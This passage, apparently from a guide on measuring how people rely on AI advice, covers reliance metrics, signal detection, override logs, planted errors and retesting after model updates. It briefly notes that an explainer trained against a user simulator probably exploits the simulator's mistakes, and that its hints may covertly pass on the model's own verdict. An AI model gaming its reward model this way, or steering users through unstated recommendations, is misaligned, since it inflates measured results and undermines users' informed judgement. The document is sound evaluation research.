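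Stated trust predicts reliance on AI advice only loosely, as it did with older automation. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, the correlation between people's trust ratings and how often they followed the advice was 0.425, so trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in reliance. Reliance can also change without a matching change in trust ratings. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with an AI's verdict to help them. Half of them also saw which words had influenced the verdict. This group's average trust was 4.40 out of 7, compared with 4.45 for the others, yet they switched to the AI's correct verdicts more often.

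Average accuracy is a better measure, but it can hide new errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, an assistant that answers questions about skin diseases and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries answered each of 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer with its citations and could change their own. Across the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse.

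Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, for a net gain of 87 right answers. Few hospitals would want an assistant that led to 187 corrections and 100 new errors, even though the average would be the same.

### Counting the decisions that advice could change

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that keep these effects apart. Both require the user to answer before she sees the advice.

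RAIR = times the user switched to the copilot's right answer / times she was wrong at first and the copilot was right

RSR = times the user kept her right answer / times she was right at first and the copilot was wrong

RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance. A user who always knew whether to rely on the copilot or on herself would score 100% on both. The measures leave out cases where her first answer matches the copilot's advice, because her final answer then doesn't show which of the two she relied on.

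The counts that Chanda and colleagues report are detailed enough to sort all 736 decisions.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Physician's final answer | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 467 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 31 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 61 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 |
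| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 44 |

RAIR is 110 out of 171, or 64.3% (95% confidence interval 56.9% to 71.4%). RSR is 31 out of 48, or 64.6% (51.0% to 78.4%).

Chanda and colleagues class this as appropriate reliance because both rates are above one half, which is a generous standard. In the 219 cases where either the physician or CORA was right but not both, the physicians ended up right 141 times. They would have been right 171 times if they had copied CORA. Over all 736 decisions, CORA was right 87.5% of the time, and the physicians did worse with its help than it did alone. The paper's title warns of false reliance, but physicians rejected right advice more often (61 times) than they gave in to wrong advice (17 times).

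The table also shows why RSR covers only 17 of the 23 right answers that physicians changed to wrong ones. In the other six cases, the physician and CORA had both chosen the right answer before the physician changed hers. Chanda and colleagues don't explain these cases. The physicians may have clicked the wrong option, or a weak citation may have made them doubt a good answer. A designer should count such reversals separately, since RSR omits them and they could be a sign that the explanation is creating unwarranted doubt.

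### When a citation looks convincing

Before making a final decision, each physician marked whether each cited passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer. Physicians were instructed to judge this separately from whether they thought the answer was right. Their reliance on CORA differed greatly depending on what they had marked.

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to right advice (RAIR) | Kept a right answer against wrong advice (RSR) |
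|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

So when CORA was wrong but a citation seemed to support it, physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. On questions where at least two of three physicians saw support, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% on the rest. If anything, they gave too much weight to a lack of support. In the 75 cases in the bottom row, CORA was right twice as often as the physician, but physicians switched to its right answer only about a third of the time.

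Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so the table doesn't prove that citations caused the difference. A physician who already finds an answer convincing may be more likely both to see support in the citation and to switch. The two RSR figures are based on 23 and 25 decisions, and the lower one could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. Because nobody saw CORA's answers without citations, the study can't show how much of the overall gain came from the citations. Physicians may have corrected some answers simply because they looked at the question again.

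An experiment that varied the answer and the citation independently would settle this. Right and wrong answers would each appear with a passage that proves the answer, one that is only about the same disease, one that contradicts the answer, or no passage. Chanda and colleagues suspect that the passages that are only on the right topic cause the harm. The register entry for the boiler invoice is also on topic without proving the answer, since the boiler may still heat the flat upstairs.

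### Willingness to follow and ability to tell

A user can have a high RAIR because she recognises good advice or because she accepts nearly everything. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by comparing two rates for advice that contradicts her: H, the share of right advice she follows, and F, the share of wrong advice she follows. H equals RAIR, and F equals 1 − RSR.

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

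c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so Z(50%) is 0 and Z(84%) is about 1. The first measure, d′, is how well she tells right advice from wrong, and is zero if she follows both equally often. The second, c, is her threshold for accepting advice, and is negative if she tends to accept it and positive if she tends to reject it.

| CORA's citations | H | F | d′ | c |
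|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 64% | 35% | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| At least one judged supportive | 77% | 65% | 0.34 | −0.56 |
| None judged supportive | 34% | 8% | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The physicians' thresholds were very different in the last two rows. When they saw support, they accepted most advice and had little ability left to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, though the d′ values are rough because there were so few cases.

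If users struggle to tell right advice from wrong (a low d′), the explanations need better content, such as a fact that would expose a wrong answer. If users are too inclined to accept or reject advice overall (a misplaced c), showing them the copilot's record may be enough. CORA was right in 78% of the contested cases, so physicians should have leaned towards accepting its advice, assuming that accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice do equal harm. On average, they didn't lean either way.

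*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found the same reluctance in ten combined datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on subjects from skin cancer to faked videos. People adopted right advice that contradicted them only 34% of the time, and resisted wrong advice 80% of the time. Those rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly 0.6. In the datasets that included explanations, they didn't consistently raise d′ or lower c.

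Berger and colleagues compared giving people the AI's advice with a procedure in which nobody gets advice. One person and the AI answer separately, and if their answers differ, a second person decides. This procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average, although it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It's a useful benchmark for any explanation. If a firm can afford a second opinion on disputed invoices, advice with an explanation should lead to more accurate decisions than this procedure does.

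Signal detection can also reveal changes that accuracy scores don't show. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of words contained a given theme. Some had no AI, and others had various kinds of help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. But people who got recommendations needed less evidence before they said the theme was there, especially if the recommendation came with an explanation. The threshold c here measures willingness to report a theme, not willingness to accept advice. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same threshold as people without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who got a recommendation without an explanation.

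Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias. It needn't be harmful, because participants were very cautious to begin with and the recommendations moved them towards the middle. If the task were identifying suspects, though, the same shift would mean more false accusations. Their claim that experts are just as susceptible is weaker, since the "experts" were members of the public who knew more about the puzzles.

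### Agreement and influence

Product teams often track how often users' final answers match the copilot's, because the software already records this. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed four medical studies with over 300 clinicians and showed that this figure is a poor measure of the AI's influence. Clinicians' final answers matched the AI's 71% of the time in a study of knee MRI scans and 72% in a study of spine X-rays. But the radiologists who read the MRI scans had mostly agreed with the AI before they saw its answer, and its advice had little effect on their answers.

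Their influence index measures this by subtracting the user's agreement with the AI before the advice from their agreement after it, with both corrected for chance agreement. The index was zero for the MRI scans and 0.27 for the X-rays, even though the agreement rates were nearly identical. The X-ray figure is uncertain because that study had only seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

Campagner and colleagues also criticise RAIR and RSR for using only part of the data. They prefer odds ratios that include every decision, such as

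automation bias = [O / (N − O)] ÷ [K / (N − K)]

where O is the number of times users gave up a right answer for wrong advice, K the number of times they kept it, and N the number of all decisions. For CORA, O is 17, K is 31 and N is 736, which gives 0.54. Dividing 17 by 31 gives 0.55. The other 688 decisions add almost nothing, because none of them shows what a physician did when wrong advice contradicted her right answer. Campagner and colleagues also write that the measure equals 1 when RSR is 0, but by their own formula it equals 1 when RSR is 50%. RSR is simpler and loses very little.

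Their more useful idea is to look at cases where the user and the AI agree from the start. If both are wrong and the explanation makes the user less confident, it has helped, even if she keeps her answer. RAIR and RSR don't measure this benefit. In the CORA study, physicians corrected none of the 44 answers that they and CORA both got wrong, so there were many cases where an explanation might have helped.

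### Setting up the test

The designer needs cases with known answers, such as old invoices that a tax specialist has checked. The test should use the copilot's real advice on those invoices, including its mistakes, because invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

A test of explanations needs one group that sees the copilot's answers without them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing the explanation. Seeing the explanation also made them more confident. Without the middle measurement, the explanation would have seemed to raise accuracy by almost 12 points.

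Participants should be people who will use the product, with novices and experts in separate groups. They can know that the copilot makes mistakes, but not how many or where.

Measuring RAIR and RSR requires users to answer before they see the copilot's advice, which may change how they respond to it. This makes the measures awkward to use if the finished product will show the advice immediately. The designer can add one group that sees the advice immediately and another that works without the copilot, then compare their accuracy on the cases where the copilot is wrong. If people working alone get 70% of those cases right and people with the copilot get 40%, the wrong advice is lowering accuracy, though the designer can't tell which users would have been right without it.

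The test advice should be wrong as often as the users are when they work alone, so that equal numbers of decisions count towards RSR and RAIR. This assumes that the users' errors and the copilot's are unrelated. If h is the users' accuracy alone and w is the share of wrong advice, a share h × w of the decisions counts towards RSR and (1 − h)(1 − w) towards RAIR, and the two are equal when w = 1 − h. The bookkeepers are right on 70% of awkward invoices, so 30% of the proposals should be wrong. Then 21 decisions in every 100 count towards each measure. If half the advice were wrong, as it was in Schemmer and colleagues' study, 35 decisions in 100 would count towards RSR but only 15 towards RAIR.

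He can then work out how many decisions he needs. For a rate near 65%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 87 relevant cases and 5 points with 350. To compare two explanations with a 10-point margin on the difference, he needs about 175 relevant cases for each. That takes roughly 830 decisions per explanation, or 21 bookkeepers with 40 invoices each.

Decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other, so a test needs more people than it would if the decisions were independent. With a mild correlation of 0.1 between one person's relevant decisions, the number needed rises to about 37. Many experiments on explanations have fewer participants than this, which is one reason their results conflict.

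Users who catch most errors in a test where 30% of the advice is wrong may catch far fewer in a product that is wrong 5% of the time, because people get worse at finding things that seldom occur. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled data missed more targets as the targets became rarer. In one experiment, they missed over half of them when only 10% of the items were targets. A smaller group should therefore work through a long run of mostly correct advice, with a few errors late in the session.

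The accuracy that users reach in such a test isn't the accuracy they will reach at work, because the product will usually be right more often. The designer can estimate the real figure with a formula that Berger and colleagues use:

accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × RSR + (1 − h) × a × RAIR

where a is the copilot's accuracy in real use. The formula assumes that users' errors are unrelated to the copilot's and that nobody drops an answer the copilot shares.

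In the hotel review study, Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, although it was normally right 86% of the time. People working alone were right about 55% of the time. Highlighting words to explain the AI's advice raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, while RSR fell slightly from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could be chance. Final accuracy was 53.9% without the highlighting and 56.3% with it, which was also not a significant difference. If people had behaved the same way with the AI at its normal accuracy, the formula gives a final accuracy of about 64% without the highlighting and 68% with it. The explanation looks more worthwhile on those figures, but they also show how much help people were refusing, since copying the AI would have given them 86%.

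### Training the explainer on users' decisions

A designer with enough test results can use them to improve the explanations automatically. Shu and colleagues did this for spotting AI-written text. They took Reddit posts from before ChatGPT existed and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one. Language models then wrote short hints for each text, such as "Look for em dashes", without saying whether AI had written it. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 judgements with these hints.

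The researchers used the judgements to train a simulator, a set of five small neural networks that estimates how likely a reader is to say "AI" after seeing a particular text and hint. Given two hints for the same new text, it picked the more helpful one 64.1% of the time. They then had the language model Qwen 3.6 write eight hints for each text and rewarded it for each hint by

reward = log q

where q is the simulator's estimate of the chance that a reader would judge the text correctly. The logarithm makes bad hints especially costly. A fall in q from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the reward by 0.12, while a fall from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers it by 0.41. Smaller penalties kept the hints short and stopped the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

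Finally, 1,277 new participants judged texts that the researchers had set aside. The groups differed in how Qwen had learned to write the hints.

| What readers saw | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Text only | 50.2% |
| Hints from the untrained model | 51.2% |
| Hints trained on what people preferred | 54.0% |
| Hints trained on whether the model's own verdict was right | 54.7% |
| Hints trained on decisions by simulated users | 55.2% |
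| Hints trained on people's decisions | 63.8% |

The method also worked on a second task, guessing a US politician's party from a speech. Readers were right 50.7% of the time without hints and 61.7% of the time with trained hints.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to write more useful explanations if its reward comes from what people do with them. But the simulator predicted that readers would be right 71.2% of the time with the final hints, and they were right only 63.7% of the time before statistical adjustment. A model trained against a simulator probably also learns to exploit the simulator's mistakes, so designers should never report the simulator's prediction in place of results from a new test with people.

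The hints may also have helped because the model learned to pass on its own guess through the signs it chose to mention. On texts by AI, 81.4% of the best hints pointed to signs of AI writing, compared with less than 40% for the other kinds. This explanation would be less encouraging, because readers would be following an unstated recommendation, and the experiment doesn't measure how well they resisted it when it was wrong. If the recommendation is what helps, stating it plainly would probably help more. The version of the model trained on its own verdicts got 85.6% of the texts right by itself, far more than readers did with any hints.

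The participants were unpaid volunteers who judged short posts and got the correct answer after each one. An accountant or a doctor brings more knowledge to a case. Few employers could also collect 21,000 decisions with known answers.

### Why simulated users aren't enough

Having a language model play the user would be far cheaper, but when Shu and colleagues tried it, explanations that suited the model did little for people (the 55.2% in the table). They replaced all 21,263 human judgements with judgements from Qwen 3.6. With the ordinary hints, the simulated readers were right 76.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% for people. The researchers think Qwen had little need of a hint because it could already recognise AI writing.

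Simulated users have a similar problem in tests of website designs. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) compared where people and language models click first when they look for something on a page. When a label closely matches the wording of the task, the model tends to predict where the designer intended people to click, not where they do click. A designer wants to learn where the two differ. Simulated users can still catch confusing wording or a missing button in an early draft, before the designer takes up real bookkeepers' time.

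### Reading the override records

After release, users make decisions with the copilot, but nobody knows the right answers in advance. The software should at least record each proposal, what the user did with it, how long they took, which sources they opened and any later correction.

Overrides get the most attention. A review cited in *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. *Learning from Disagreement* argues that overrides, which hospitals usually treat as a failure, are valuable evidence that developers could use to train the system, because they show which action an expert who knows the patient prefers.

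Overrides are good evidence only once someone has checked who was right, because experts also override good advice. If developers had trained CORA on physicians' choices, its training data would have included the 61 cases where physicians rejected a correct answer.

Errors that users accept are harder to find because they look the same as correct proposals in the log. The firm can look for them by checking a random sample of accepted proposals. Suppose the copilot makes 1,000 proposals in a month and the bookkeepers override 60. A second bookkeeper, who sees neither the proposals nor the first decisions, categorises the invoices for all 60 overrides and for a random 94 of the 940 accepted proposals. She finds that 45 of the overrides were justified and that four of the 94 accepted proposals were wrong. That suggests about 40 accepted errors in all, so the copilot was wrong about 85 times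 and the bookkeepers caught 45 of those errors, or 53%. This estimate is rough because the sample contained only four errors, and the true share could be anywhere from a third to three quarters. The 6% override rate alone doesn't measure the share of errors that bookkeepers catch.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes a similar routine for hospitals. Senior clinicians and safety staff would regularly look for clusters of overrides, changes in the time people spend on the AI's output, and reports of near misses. They would also hold a review after any incident, sudden change in performance or software update. A cluster of overrides is more informative than a total. If overrides suddenly double for one supplier, someone can check whether the copilot has begun to misread that supplier's invoices or the bookkeepers have heard a rumour about the supplier.

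### Planting errors

An employer can also measure attention directly by planting a few known errors in the copilot's output. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and disputed 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points on the rating scale and 55% of those off by four.

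At those rates, even careful experts would usually be wrong when they disputed a good copilot's output. If the copilot is wrong on five outputs in 100, they would catch about two of the errors and dispute nine or ten correct outputs. This is another reason not to treat every override as a correction.

Planted errors should resemble the copilot's real ones, which the monthly sample provides. They should also be rare, since users who see them often will become more alert than usual or lose trust in the copilot that it deserves. The software has to reveal each planted error before it can affect a tax return or a patient. In medicine, it's safer to use old cases in a separate session. Users should know that some errors are planted. The employer should use the results to improve the explanations, not to judge employees, because people who fear for their jobs will start rejecting everything that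 looks slightly odd.

### Testing again when the model changes

A software update that makes the copilot more accurate can make its users' results less accurate. In the earlier example, the bookkeeper got 86 of 100 invoices right by accepting the copilot's domestic proposals and deciding the foreign invoices herself. Suppose an update lowers the copilot's score on the 70 domestic invoices from 65 to 59 but raises its score on the 30 foreign ones from 15 to 25, so its total rises from 80 to 84. If she keeps her old habit, she gets 59 domestic invoices right by accepting the copilot's proposals and 21 foreign ones right herself, so her total falls to 80.

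The designer can catch this before the update goes out by running the new model on old invoices with known answers and comparing its errors with the old model's for each type of invoice. This needs no users and takes little time. He should keep the test set away from anyone who trains or adjusts the model and add recent invoices regularly, or the results will look better than they should. If the new model does better or worse on some types, he repeats the test with users on those types. He should also tell the bookkeepers what changed in plain words, such as "Now more reliable on foreign invoices, less reliable on domestic ones", and check a larger sample of accepted domestic proposals for the first few weeks.
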